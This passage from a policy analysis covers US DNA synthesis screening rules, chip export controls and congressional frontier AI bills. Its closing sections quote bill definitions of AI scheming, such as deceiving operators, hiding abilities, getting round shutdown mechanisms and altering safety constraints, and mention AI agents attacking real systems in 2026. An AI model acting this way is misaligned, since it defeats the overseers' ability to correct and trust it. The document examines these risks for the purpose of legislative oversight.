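| Replace or revise the screening framework (90 days) | 3 August 2025 | New policy on 5 November 2026, 15 months late |
| Replace or revise the policy on high-risk research (120 days) | 2 September 2025 | New policy on 20 July 2026, over ten months late |
| Produce a strategy, and any legislation needed, for research without federal funding (180 days) | 1 November 2025 | In July 2026 officials were still leaving the question to a working group |

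The delay left laboratories with the old rule, which officials had promised to replace, and no new text. In September 2026, ASPR's *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, a web page from the federal preparedness agency, still carried a notice that it would be updated when a new framework appeared. Institutions had also prepared for a Biden policy on high-risk pathogen research that was due to take effect on 6 May 2025, but Trump ordered its replacement the day before, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*.

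The research policy that finally emerged, *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), bans federal money for dangerous gain-of-function work and sends borderline proposals to an independent review body. It places few restrictions on AI. The policy applies as usual to scientists who plan to make a computer-designed organism, but it does not prohibit purely computational research, including building models that design new biological agents, unless the work involves a foreign entity of concern. The science office will convene a group of agencies to monitor developments where AI and biology meet.

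That leaves the riskiest biological design tools largely outside the rule, which is defensible while a design is only a file and many of these tools also help develop medicines. The monitoring group has no stated power to act on what it sees. Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) discusses the policy alongside the administration's Genesis Mission, which promotes AI for scientific discovery, so the White House is both encouraging this field and planning to monitor it.

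Scientists disagreed about the rest of the policy. Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist who has long wanted tighter controls on such research, thought agencies could apply it too permissively or too restrictively. Gronvall thought its purpose was to discourage infectious disease research generally. Both comments appear in SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews*.

### What the November 2026 policy requires

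The fullest account of the screening policy is *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, by two biosecurity specialists at the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit that works on catastrophic threats. Anyone who receives federal life-science money, directly or through another recipient, must buy synthetic DNA and RNA, and the benchtop machines that make them, only from certified "Adherent Suppliers". To qualify, suppliers must screen every order of 50 nucleotides or more with software that NIST has verified. They must also verify their customers, report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years.

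Benchtop machines must not run any job that verified screening software has not authorised, except for limited offline use under conditions that NIST has checked. The 2024 framework covered the sale of these machines but did not include this requirement.

The largest improvement is in how officials will check compliance. Under the earlier system, suppliers largely vouched for themselves. NIST will now write the standards, maintain the list of dangerous sequences, and test both software and suppliers by trying to get past them. A scientist who breaks the rule can lose federal funding immediately and be barred from receiving more for up to five years, and one person's violation can count against a whole university. A false assurance of compliance could also lead to a case under the False Claims Act, the law against defrauding the government.

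By the five survival tests, screening serves the same function as in 2024 and is more strongly binding, but it still covers only federally funded buyers. Under the text, agencies should apply the policy in a way that encourages suppliers to screen all orders, but NTI found no mechanism for achieving this. Suppliers with both kinds of customer may well screen everyone, since running two systems would be awkward, but a supplier that sells only to private buyers has little reason to pay for screening.

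The policy takes effect in stages over 340 days, so it will not be in full force until October 2027. Biden's framework was due to reach the same 50-nucleotide minimum in October 2026. If suppliers would have met that date, the change of administration delayed the safeguard by up to a year, but the new version includes independent tests and penalties.

Experts who spoke to Science mostly saw progress. Wang reports that Drew Endy of Stanford University considered the move from voluntary to verified screening a real improvement, and that Kevin Esvelt of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology thought the policy would make DNA harder to misuse. Esvelt also found some key wording vague and hoped suppliers would extend the checks to all their customers.

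It is harder to decide how much to publish about NIST's tests than about most safety measures. Outsiders need some results to judge whether the system works, but Monrad and colleagues want policies and disclosures to leave enough uncertainty that a criminal can't easily tell which suppliers might miss a dangerous order. NIST could publish how many suppliers passed and how the average changed, without naming the weak ones.

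### The Action Plan, the biotechnology commission and Congress

The AI Action Plan, released after the May 2025 order but before its first missed deadline, restored the connection to AI that the order had left out. Its biosecurity section warned that AI could give malicious actors new ways to make pathogens. It recommended that all institutions with federal research funding use only suppliers that screen sequences and verify customers, and that agencies enforce this rather than rely on suppliers' own assurances. It also recommended that officials help suppliers share information about suspicious customers, and that CAISI work with security agencies to evaluate models for such risks.

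The November 2026 policy largely carries out the recommendation on enforcement. It also creates a useful channel for reporting flagged orders to federal authorities such as the FBI, though this is not the same as suppliers warning one another.

The National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology, which Congress created, had already supported screening in its final report of April 2025. That report mainly argues for heavy investment to keep the United States from losing its lead in biotechnology to China, so the commission treated screening as part of competing well. An ARI (2026) briefing on gene-synthesis legislation lists the commission's report and the Action Plan among several policy agendas that include screening.

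Only Congress can easily close the gap for private buyers, and it has had bills to do so since 2023. Those most relevant to the present rule are:

- The Nucleic Acid Standards for Biosecurity Act (H.R. 3029), which Representatives Andrea Salinas, a Democrat, and Rich McCormick, a Republican, introduced in April 2025. It revived a 2024 bill that would have had NIST develop technical standards.
- The Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act (S. 3741), which Senators Tom Cotton, a Republican, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, introduced in January 2026. Mehta and Hopkins call it the first bipartisan bill to require screening in the private sector.
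- H.R. 10197, a bipartisan House bill on the security of DNA synthesis. PolicySoup's *H.R. 10197 (119th)* (2026) records its introduction on 31 August 2026 and its referral to the House Committee on Energy and Commerce.

S. 3741 and H.R. 10197 were still pending in mid-November. NTI wants their sponsors to merge them into one law early in the next Congress, which begins in January 2027. Under its proposal, the Commerce Department would have a year to issue binding rules for every supplier and machine maker, whoever the buyer was. A statute would also be harder to undo than the November policy, which is an executive document that a later president could weaken as easily as Trump replaced Biden's.

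The bills have unusually broad support. In June 2026 the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI signed an open letter calling for mandatory screening, together with Nobel laureates, security officials and leaders of American DNA manufacturers. *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026), from the Foundation for American Innovation, which helped organise the letter, presents this breadth as the letter's main strength. The AI executives were asking Congress to regulate another industry's product, which would place little burden on their own companies. The manufacturers' signatures are better evidence of support, because manufacturers would have to do the screening.

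Companies that already screen have a commercial reason to want a universal screening rule, because they bear a cost that less careful rivals avoid. The November policy acknowledges this problem in its preamble. The American Enterprise Institute's *Why Universal Gene Synthesis Screening Protects American Biotech* argues that such a rule would give compliant companies an advantage and shut others out of the world's largest market. That market is big enough to influence foreign suppliers too. Mehta and Hopkins estimate that the US accounts for 30–40% of synthetic DNA purchases worldwide, and think that a rule covering the whole US market could plausibly reduce the risk from about half of global orders. They also warn that large suppliers could shape the rules to burden small competitors.

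In December 2025, the European Commission proposed mandatory screening for everyone who sells or makes synthetic DNA in the European Union, with fines of up to 5% of global annual revenue. Mehta and Hopkins expect adoption in 2027. If that happens before Congress acts, screening laws will cover private buyers in the European Union but not in the United States.

### New duties and shrinking agencies

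The November policy gives NIST most of the work but makes its duties "subject to the availability of funding". Endy was not certain the money would arrive and noted that NIST had a lot to do in a short time. Every other part of the policy depends on NIST's work, because suppliers cannot use verified software until NIST has verified some. Esvelt expected a heavy new workload for the biosafety officers who oversee laboratories at universities and other institutions.

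Screening is also only one protection against outbreaks, and the administration has reduced some of the others. The Department of Health and Human Services announced in March 2025 that its staff would fall from 82,000 to 62,000. In August it began winding down 22 mRNA vaccine projects worth nearly $500 million, saying the vaccines protected poorly against respiratory infections. Scientists can design mRNA vaccines quickly once they know a pathogen's genetic sequence, so these vaccines are especially useful against an unfamiliar pathogen. Mehta and Hopkins write that cuts to the department's workforce and budgets have stalled important biosecurity policy work.

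Gronvall told Science that screening was necessary but only one tool among many, and wanted more spending on vaccine research and hospital readiness, which would help whether an outbreak was natural or deliberate. The structure of a long Harvard report, *Deterrence by Resilience* (Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues, 2026), suggests a similar view. The report covers screening in one part of a chapter on prevention and has separate chapters on detecting outbreaks, tracing their source, responding and recovering.

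Tighter rules on dangerous research could also hinder defence. When Trump signed the May 2025 order, NTI's *Executive Order on Safety and Security in Biological Research Holds Promise* welcomed its screening provisions and described them as part of a long bipartisan tradition. It also warned that the order threatened research that protects Americans from biological threats. The later policy partly addresses this concern by exempting the development of essential medical countermeasures, but its vague definitions may still discourage scientists from proposing useful work close to what it restricts.

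The screening rule, which costs far less than a vaccine programme and works at an earlier stage, is still useful despite the cuts. Making it stricter reduces the chance of a deliberate outbreak by an unknown amount. But any assessment of how well the country is protected should also include the cuts, because a weaker health system makes every outbreak worse, including those unrelated to AI.

### Did biology survive because it was already a security matter?

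A common explanation for why the biological rules survived is that officials had treated pathogens as a security threat long before anyone worried about chatbots, and the history supports this. After scientists made poliovirus from synthetic material in 2002, companies and the government began working on screening, and a federal advisory board recommended attention to DNA orders in 2006. The first Trump administration issued a National Biodefense Strategy in 2018. Lutnick's list of "demonstrable risks" for the renamed testing centre included biosecurity. The May 2025 order shows that officials could justify screening without mentioning AI, so they did not need to defend it as AI safety.

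Several other biological measures did not survive, which counts against this explanation. Developers' duty to report their tests of models for biological-weapons risks ended when Executive Order 14110 was revoked. Pandemic preparedness, also a security matter by any ordinary definition, lost staff and vaccine projects. Even screening was delayed 15 months past its deadline, which suggests that being a recognised security issue did not make it urgent.

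Two other causes probably helped as much. Anger about the origins of COVID-19 and about American funding of research in China gave Trump his own reasons to sign an order on biological research, and that order included screening. Many of the DNA suppliers that had to comply also already screened their orders and wanted the government to make their competitors do the same, so the rule could be presented as fair competition instead of red tape.

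Screening also puts no burden on AI developers, the companies that the administration most wanted to free from regulation.

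## Are chip export controls a safety measure?

Chip export controls, unlike DNA screening, cost a leading American AI company sales. Nvidia designs most of the chips that developers use to train frontier models, and since 2022 it has needed a licence to sell the best of them to China. The controls survived the change of administration, but officials have revised which sales they allow several times since. Both administrations defended the controls mainly as a way to protect national security and America's lead over China. Whether the controls also make AI safer depends on their effects.

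### How the controls work

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) runs the controls under a 2018 statute. Whether an export needs a licence depends on how powerful the chip is, where it is going, and who will own or use it. According to the National Law Review, BIS issued three rules in October 2023 that updated its original controls on chips and chipmaking equipment and added companies to the Entity List, a trade blacklist.

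BIS measures a chip's power by its total processing performance, or TPP:

TPP = trillions of operations per second × bit length of each operation

Bit length is the number of binary digits in the numbers that the chip multiplies. A chip can usually perform about twice as many operations on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit ones, so multiplying speed by bit length gives roughly the same score for both. The calculation below uses the rated 16-bit speeds of three Nvidia chips.

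| Chip | Trillion operations per second | TPP | Memory bandwidth (gigabytes per second) |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 989 | 989 × 16 = 15,824 | 3,350 |
| H20 | 148 | 148 × 16 = 2,368 | 4,000 |
| H200 | 989 | 989 × 16 = 15,824 | 4,800 |

Under the 2023 rules, a data-centre chip with a TPP of 4,800 or more needs a licence for export to China. The H100 and H200 have more than three times that TPP. BIS also covers some weaker chips, because a buyer could otherwise replace one large chip with several small ones. The rules for these chips also use performance density, which is TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimetres. A chip with a TPP of 2,400 or more needs a licence if its density is 1.6 or more, and a chip with a TPP of 1,600 or more needs one if its density is 3.2 or more.

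Nvidia designed the H20 to fit under both limits. Its TPP is 2,368, below the limit of 2,400, and its density is about 2.9 (2,368 ÷ 814).

The H20 runs finished models much better than its TPP score suggests. To produce each new word, a chip has to fetch the model's parameters from memory, and the speed of fetching often matters more than the speed of arithmetic. The H20 has faster memory than the H100, but TPP doesn't measure memory.

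BIS's Group D:5 contains the countries under an American arms embargo, including China, and BIS generally treats Macau the same way. Since November 2023, companies headquartered in any of these places have needed a licence even to receive chips in other countries. BIS repeated this in guidance on 31 May 2026, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits*. A licence requirement is not always a ban. Officials refuse most applications under a "presumption of denial", but under "case-by-case review" they consider each one on its merits.

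### From the diffusion rule to the H200

On 13 January 2025, a week before leaving office, the Biden administration issued its most ambitious chip rule. Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* explains that the rule required a licence to send advanced chips anywhere in the world. It required the same for the unpublished weights of models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* describes the rule's security requirements for storing the chips.

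This was the chip rule closest to the older safety agenda. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI* describes the rule's aim as keeping advanced AI from malicious actors while giving access to those who accepted "safety and security mitigations". Exporters had until 15 May 2025 to comply with most of the rule. That month, after protests from industry and allied governments, BIS announced that it would not enforce it. The provision on model weights would have been the first export control on frontier models themselves, and the later rules did not include a replacement for that provision.

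In April 2025 the administration tightened the controls on China by requiring Nvidia to get a licence to export its H20 chips there, because the chips might end up in a Chinese supercomputer. It reversed this decision in July, and in August Nvidia agreed to pay the government 15% of its revenue from H20 sales to China.

The next concession was much larger. Trump met the Chinese leader, Xi Jinping, in October 2025. In December he announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers and pay 25% of the proceeds to the United States, according to ABC News' *What to know about Nvidia, its chips and US export policy* (2026). The H200's TPP is almost seven times the H20's.

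The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put the decision into law on 15 January. It moved chips with a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review. AMD's MI325X, at about 20,900, only just qualifies. Nvidia's newer Blackwell B200, at about 36,000, does not. An exporter has to meet several conditions:

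- Sales of the chip to China and Macau may not exceed half of its sales in the United States.
- The exports may not delay American customers' orders or take factory capacity from chips meant for them.
- An independent American laboratory must test samples from every shipment in the United States.
- The buyer must check its own customers and prevent barred parties from using the chips remotely.

The limits on volume and supply protect American buyers, and the laboratory tests and customer checks make cheating harder. But BIS does not ask what models the buyer intends to train or whether the buyer will test them for dangerous abilities.

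The rule also kept the presumption of denial for Chinese companies' sites outside China, so a Chinese company had a better chance of getting H200s for Shanghai than for Kuala Lumpur. *Trump Just Got Handed a Warning From Both Parties* (Nash, 2026) describes documents showing that the administration used its discretion to approve very large sales to Chinese companies.

### Renting chips in other countries

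Chinese developers could usually rent the chips that they were unable to buy. Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) traces this to a January 2009 BIS opinion, reaffirmed in 2014, that selling computing power over a network is not an export. A data centre in Malaysia with a non-Chinese owner could therefore import Nvidia's best chips and let a Chinese company train models on them.

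BIS narrowed this opening on 19 November 2026. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), an exporter now needs a licence if it knows the chips will go to a data centre providing "significant" computing power, defined as a combined total processing performance (TPP) above 12 million, to companies headquartered in a D:5 country or Macau. Operators cannot avoid the rule by dividing the work among several sites that function as one, or by taking on Chinese customers after the chips arrive. Data centres already serving such customers above the threshold have 90 days to get a licence.

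The threshold is low by the standards of frontier training:

12,000,000 ÷ 15,824 ≈ 758 H100 chips

At 16 bits, 12 million TPP equals 7.5 × 10^17 operations per second. A training run of 10^26 operations would take more than four years at that rate, even if the chips always ran at full speed. The rule therefore also covers much smaller projects, including research experiments and running finished models for customers. It exempts the recommendation systems of online shops and social media companies.

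Exporters now also need a licence to ship advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk that buyers will pass them on. American companies' operations there are exempt if the exporters file reports. *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) adds that Commerce may impose import restrictions or other penalties on countries that tolerate evasion.

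BIS presented all this as bringing the rules on remote use into line with those on physical shipments. Its announcement, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2026), also says that the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule, which agencies rarely say about their own regulations. The new rule formally removed most of the diffusion rule, including the control on model weights.

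Its timing had much to do with the controversy over Megaspeed, a Singapore company that American officials suspect of diverting Nvidia chips. *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole* (Dille, 2026) calls it the first policy response to that controversy.

### The bills in the annual defence package

Congress had been trying to take some of these decisions away from the administration since 2025. The GAIN AI Act would have made chipmakers serve American customers before exporting to China and other countries of concern. Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat, offered it as an amendment to the annual defence bill in September 2025 (Congressional Record, 2025). The Senate passed it, but negotiators dropped it after lobbying by the White House and Nvidia, according to Lawfare.

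Its main idea reappeared in the January rule's protections for American buyers. Those protections help American developers get chips, but they do little for safety unless supplies are so short that China receives fewer chips as a result.

In December 2026 three other bills were close to becoming law as part of the next defence package. Banks and Warren's AI OVERWATCH Act would write into law a ban on selling the most capable chips to adversaries. For weaker chips such as the H200, the Commerce Department would have to certify that conditions were met and give Congress 30 days' notice before approving a licence, according to a summary by FDD Action (2026), an advocacy group that supports the bill. The House version lets Congress block an export through a joint resolution (House Foreign Affairs Committee, *Chairman Mast Introduces AI OVERWATCH Act to Secure America's Technological Dominance*).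 The president can veto such a resolution, so Congress would normally need two-thirds of both chambers to stop a sale he favoured. The notice might matter more, because legislators would learn of sales that otherwise stay confidential.

Of the other two bills, the Chip Security Act would require mechanisms to detect smuggled chips, and the MATCH Act would make it harder for China to get advanced chipmaking equipment from foreign suppliers, according to Rocco in *Senate NDAA Takes Major Step to Strengthen AI Chip Export Controls*.

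One such mechanism is a location check. A trusted server sends a chip a message, and the chip signs a reply with a secret key that no other chip has. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so the reply time limits how far away the chip can be:

maximum distance ≈ 200 km × reply time in milliseconds ÷ 2

A chip that responds to a server in Singapore within 10 milliseconds is at most about 1,000 kilometres away, so it cannot be in Beijing. A slow connection can make a chip seem further away than it is, but only someone who has extracted its key can make it seem nearer. This location check does not show who is using the chip remotely, and it could put off foreign buyers. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over possible tracking features in the H20, citing American lawmakers' calls for such features.

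Senator Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, backed the chip bills on 3 December, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that his approval was the last needed to attach the bills to the defense bill, and that the ban on Blackwell-class sales would last at least 18 months. Neither chamber had yet voted on the final text.

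Senator Jim Banks argues for his AI OVERWATCH Act almost entirely in terms of competition. In *Banks Secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA* (Office of Senator Jim Banks, 2026), he says the winner of an "AI race" with the Chinese Communist Party will determine future military superiority.

### The safety argument for limiting chips

The basic argument is that chips are the easiest part of AI development to control. Algorithms and data cross borders in seconds, but only a few companies can make advanced chips, and a developer needs many of them. If chips run at 40% of their rated speed, about 32,000 H100s can complete a training run of 10^26 operations in three months. A developer using the slower H20s would need about 217,000 to do the same. A government that keeps the better chips scarce can reduce the number of organisations able to train the most dangerous models.

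This matters more because the leading Chinese developers publish their models' weights. Anyone can then download a model and remove its safeguards, and the developer cannot withdraw it. If a more capable open model came out later, defenders would have more time to repair their systems. In *Statement of Jensen Huang* (Huang, 2026), his written testimony to the Senate Banking Committee, Huang defends open models partly because they let researchers study and improve AI safety. That is a real benefit, but it does not require the most capable hacking models to be open as soon as they exist.

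A lead over China could also give American developers time for precautions. But they would have to use some of the lead for that, and the government has been reluctant to ask them to, as Trump's rejection of a 90-day review showed. If a lead of about eight months is too short to allow a three-month test, controls that lengthen it may only protect faster development, without making it safer.

Export controls could have a different benefit if governments agreed to limit dangerous training. Each government would want proof that the other was complying, and chips are much easier to count than lines of code. Yonadav Shavit's *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) proposes that chips occasionally save a fingerprint of the model they are training. Inspectors could later compare these fingerprints with the developer's records to see whether it had broken the agreed limits. They would also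 need to know where the large stocks of chips were, or a government could train a forbidden model on undeclared hardware. Location checks and sales records would provide some of this information. Export controls alone do not create such an agreement, and China has little reason to help verify rules that restrict only China.

### The case that the controls serve only the race

The most obvious objection is that the controls do not restrict the developers with the most capable models. The AI agents that broke into real systems in 2026 included models from OpenAI and Anthropic, and no chip export rule limits how many chips those companies can use in the United States. A measure aimed at dangerous training anywhere would start with the largest training runs.

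The administration's willingness to trade the controls also suggests priorities other than safety. It has twice linked chip sales to payments, which give the government a financial interest in approving the sales. A 25% payment does not reduce the danger of China having a chip. The administration also relaxed the H200 rule after a summit, and Senate Democrats pressed Trump over chip controls when he met Xi again in September 2026, according to Roll Call's *AI export controls debate rages as Trump, Xi meet* (2026).

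Huang makes the commercial case for exports. He told the senators that America is best served when the world builds its AI infrastructure on American technology, but he also said that Americans should always get the best chips first and have more of them. On this view, refusing to sell gives Huawei and other Chinese chipmakers a protected market. Those companies earn money to improve their products, and Chinese programmers stop writing software for Nvidia's chips. The United States then loses the sales and the power to cut off supplies later.

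The argument that export controls speed up China's chip industry has some merit, since a chipmaker with guaranteed customers can afford to invest. But China was already building its own chip industry before 2022, and in August 2025, after Washington had allowed sales of the H20 again, Chinese officials discouraged companies from buying it. Selling chips does not seem to have changed Beijing's mind. Chinese factories also depend on foreign equipment to make the most advanced chips, so the argument is strongest against controls on chips alone and weaker if the equipment controls hold.

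### Have the controls slowed Chinese developers?

The best public estimates show that the United States has far more AI computing power than China. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz et al., 2025) found that the United States had about 75% of the computing performance in its dataset of AI supercomputers and China had about 15%. The dataset covered only a minority of the world's capacity, and Chinese owners may have disclosed less about theirs, but missing entries could not easily explain a gap this wide. American companies also spend far more on data centres, so export controls do not account for the whole gap.

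Chinese developers say that limited access to chips holds them back. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in a 2024 interview that his company's problem was the embargo on advanced chips, not money. In December 2025, DeepSeek's technical report on its V3.2 model attributed the model's narrower knowledge of the world partly to having less computing power for training. The Business Times (2026), in *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, cites unnamed sources who say Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double, to a year or more, if it loses all access to overseas data centres.

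These companies would benefit from looser controls, so they have a reason to emphasise the damage. But a technical report is an unlikely place to lobby Washington, and admitting weakness can put off customers and investors. Their statements are more consistent with CAISI's estimate of an eight-month lag than with the claim that controls have no effect.

They do not show that controls can stop a capable developer. DeepSeek trained its V3 model, released in December 2024, on 2,048 H800s, a version of the H100 that Nvidia had modified for China under the 2022 rules. The model uses 37 billion parameters for each token and learned from 14.8 trillion tokens, so training took roughly

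6 × (3.7 × 10^10) × (1.48 × 10^13) ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 operations

That is about a thirtieth of the 10^26 threshold, yet the model competed with the leading American models of its time. Chip scarcity may have pushed DeepSeek's engineers to become more efficient. Chinese developers may also have narrowed the gap by training on American models' outputs, as US agencies allege, and chip controls do not prevent this.

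Smuggling also weakens the controls, though nobody knows by how much. In a 2025 report for the Center for a New American Security, Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist estimated that smugglers brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand advanced chips into China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. At 40% of their rated speed, 140,000 H100s could complete a 10^26-operation training run in about three weeks if they were all in one place. The smuggled chips probably went to many different buyers, which makes them less useful for frontier training.

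The suspected diversions in the Nvidia affair could be on a similar scale. A headline in The Information connects more than $7 billion in chip sales to China with Huang's ties to the former Megaspeed executive. At roughly $35,000 each, that would buy about 200,000 chips. Nash reports that federal investigators are examining whether companies illegally rerouted chips, and that the Commerce Department has restricted seven Asian firms. Huang testified that he did not believe Megaspeed was diverting chips. He also said Nvidia had built software to detect smuggling, but no company could stop it alone.

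Scott opened that hearing by saying that "our national security was jeopardized" (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). Warren accused Huang of putting it at risk for profit and asked why the government had let him. Both were talking about national security, but weak enforcement is as much a problem for safety, because a smuggler who can supply a military laboratory can also supply a careless developer.

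### Which controls a safety policy would keep

The controls still bind exporters by law, as they did at the end of 2024, which makes them stronger than almost anything else in federal AI policy. Since then, they have become looser for chips like the H200 and stricter for remote use. BIS publishes its rules but generally keeps licence decisions confidential, as it did before.

A government whose main aim was safety would keep the limits on the most capable chips and on the equipment for making them, because both restrict how many organisations can train frontier models. It would probably also keep the remote-access rule. Supervised rental abroad may be safer than the H200 sales that the administration now allows, because the chips' owner can cut off a customer who starts a dangerous project, while a chip sold to a company in China is hard to recall. Officials could license such rentals on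 condition that the developer reports large training runs and tests its models before publishing their weights.

Location checks would also be worth having, both to catch smugglers and as a step towards verifying a future agreement. The diffusion rule's control on exporting model weights would be worth having too, since anyone who obtains a finished model can skip the training that chip controls are meant to prevent.

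The payments to the Treasury and the priority for American customers would matter much less to a safety policy, because neither affects how carefully anyone develops AI. Such a policy would also need to address large training runs inside the United States, which export law does not cover and which developers have not had to report to the federal government since January 2025.

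## How Congress recast frontier AI bills as national security

Only Congress can restore a federal duty to report large training runs in a way that the next president cannot revoke alone. Since December 2024, members have written several bills that would do this or go further. Most describe the danger as a national security matter, which in practice means weapons, hacking, theft and foreign adversaries. By early December 2026, none of the bills that would bind private developers had become law.

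The wording began to change before Trump returned to office. On 19 December 2024, Mitt Romney, a Utah Republican, and four other senators introduced the *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* (U.S. Senate, 2024). The bill proposed an Artificial Intelligence Safety Review Office, though its title emphasized American dominance.

The table compares that bill with its successors, including two by Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat.

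| Bill | Harm named | Trigger | Who tests | Sanction | Fate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preserving American Dominance in AI Act (December 2024) | Chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and cyber threats | More than 10^26 operations, and either general-purpose or built for a hazardous field | The developer, with a government-designed test; a Commerce Department office reviews the results | Ban on release; up to 10 years in prison; up to $1 million a day | Lapsed in January 2025 |
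| AI Risk Evaluation Act (September 2025) | Loss of control, scheming, weaponisation, threats to infrastructure, harm to civil liberties and jobs | More than 10^26 operations | The Energy Department | No release without taking part; at least $1 million a day | No vote |
| Defence bill for fiscal 2026 | Theft of and tampering with military AI; Chinese models | Purchase or use by the Defense Department | The Defense Department | Contract terms | Law since December 2025 |
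| Great American AI Act (draft, June 2026) | More than 50 deaths or injuries, or over $1 billion in damage | Frontier developers with revenue above $500 million | The developer, with audits | Up to $1 million a day | Never left draft; a narrower bill followed in July |
| Secure AI Development Act (Warner, July 2026) | Serious risks to national security, the economy, or public health and safety | Dangerous ability, whatever the model's size | The National Security Agency (NSA) | At least $100,000 a day | No vote |
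| AI Risk Management and Security Act (Warner, September 2026) | Safety and security incidents | New frontier models | A board in the Commerce Department | Enforceable standards | Blocked on 29 September 2026 |
| Senate draft by Thune, Cruz and Klobuchar (September 2026) | Catastrophic risks, above all biological and nuclear | Most advanced abilities | In dispute | Government could block a release | Talks stalled |

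### What the security wording covers

Romney's bill shows how much a security bill can include. It would have required developers to run an evaluation designed by the new office and submit the results before release. The evaluation would have measured uplift against a "baseline risk", meaning what a person could do without the model. Developers would also have had to meet federal cybersecurity standards for protecting model weights. Cloud companies and sellers of advanced chips would have had to identify their foreign customers, and owners of very large computing clusters would have had to report the clusters' locations.

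Much of this, including the compute thresholds for models and clusters, came from Executive Order 14110. The bill would have written those duties into statute and added a power to stop a model's release.

Under the bill, however, the office could have required developers to test only for chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and cyber risks. The definition of red-teaming mentions "unforeseen or undesirable system behaviors", but only where they relate to those five risks. The tests could have covered a model deceiving its overseers if the deception helped it break into a network, for example, but not if the deception was unrelated to the five risks. The office could have studied other dangers in a report to Congress every two years.

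The bill also defined deployment as giving someone outside the company access to the model. A developer could therefore have used a dangerous model internally for months before the review began.

Supporters described these limits differently. Senator Hassan's office said in *Romney, Reed, Moran, King, Hassan Introduce Legislation to Mitigate Extreme AI Risks* that the bill dealt "exclusively" with national security. MacKenzie, writing for the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation in *Senators Intro Bipartisan AI Bill to Mitigate Existential Risks*, presented it as a safeguard against both misuse and misalignment. The bill's text supports the senators' description.

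A short list of dangers made sense in 2024 because weapons and hacking were much easier to test for than a model turning against its makers. An office that can ban a product, with prison sentences for violating the ban, should probably act only on evidence that a court could assess. But AI agents' attacks on real systems in 2026 make leaving out the risk of a model turning against its makers harder to defend.

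### The bills that name loss of control

The *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, from Senators Josh Hawley (R-Missouri) and Richard Blumenthal (D-Connecticut), defines scheming as behaviour by an AI system to deceive the people who design or operate it, such as hiding its abilities or trying to get round a shutdown mechanism (U.S. Senate, 2025). Its definition of loss of control lists seven alternatives, including an AI system pursuing goals its designers did not intend or changing its own safety constraints without permission.

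Some of the definition's alternatives are too broad. A system meets the definition if it "deviates from rules" set by its operators, so a chatbot that writes 300 words when told to write 200 would arguably count. This breadth would do limited harm at first, because the definition mainly determines what the Energy Department measures, but it would become a problem if a later law attached penalties to the same words.

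The senators also wanted the department to advise Congress on whether AI might escape human control, and to propose responses that could include nationalisation. Their bill reflected more alarm about AI than the others, and its lead sponsor was a Republican, eight months into Trump's term.

The June 2026 draft by Obernolte and his Democratic colleague Lori Trahan instead defines catastrophic risk by the size of the harm, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). It therefore matters less whether a terrorist or the model itself causes the deaths. Large developers would have to publish a framework for handling such risks, including the risk that a model they use internally circumvents oversight. Romney's bill did not cover that case. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI praised the attention to loss of control but opposed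 the draft because it would override state laws for three years.

The opening definitions in *The Great American AI Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) describe acceptable risk mitigation partly in terms of a model's "anticipated benefits". That phrase could weaken the draft by letting developers argue that a very useful model justifies a larger risk.

Warner's July bill, the *Secure Artificial Intelligence Development Act of 2026* (U.S. Senate, 2026), defines security and safety incidents separately. A security incident involves someone extracting information from a system or manipulating it. A safety incident is any event that makes the system's operation more likely to endanger life, health, property or the environment, which would include a model acting against its makers. But reporting either kind would be voluntary. The compulsory part of the bill would give the NSA access to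 new models, and the agency's resulting advice would concern threats such as foreign hacking, weapons and surveillance.

### Compulsory testing, from bill to bill

Five of the proposals would require government testing or review of models before release. They differ on who carries it out and what happens when a model does badly.

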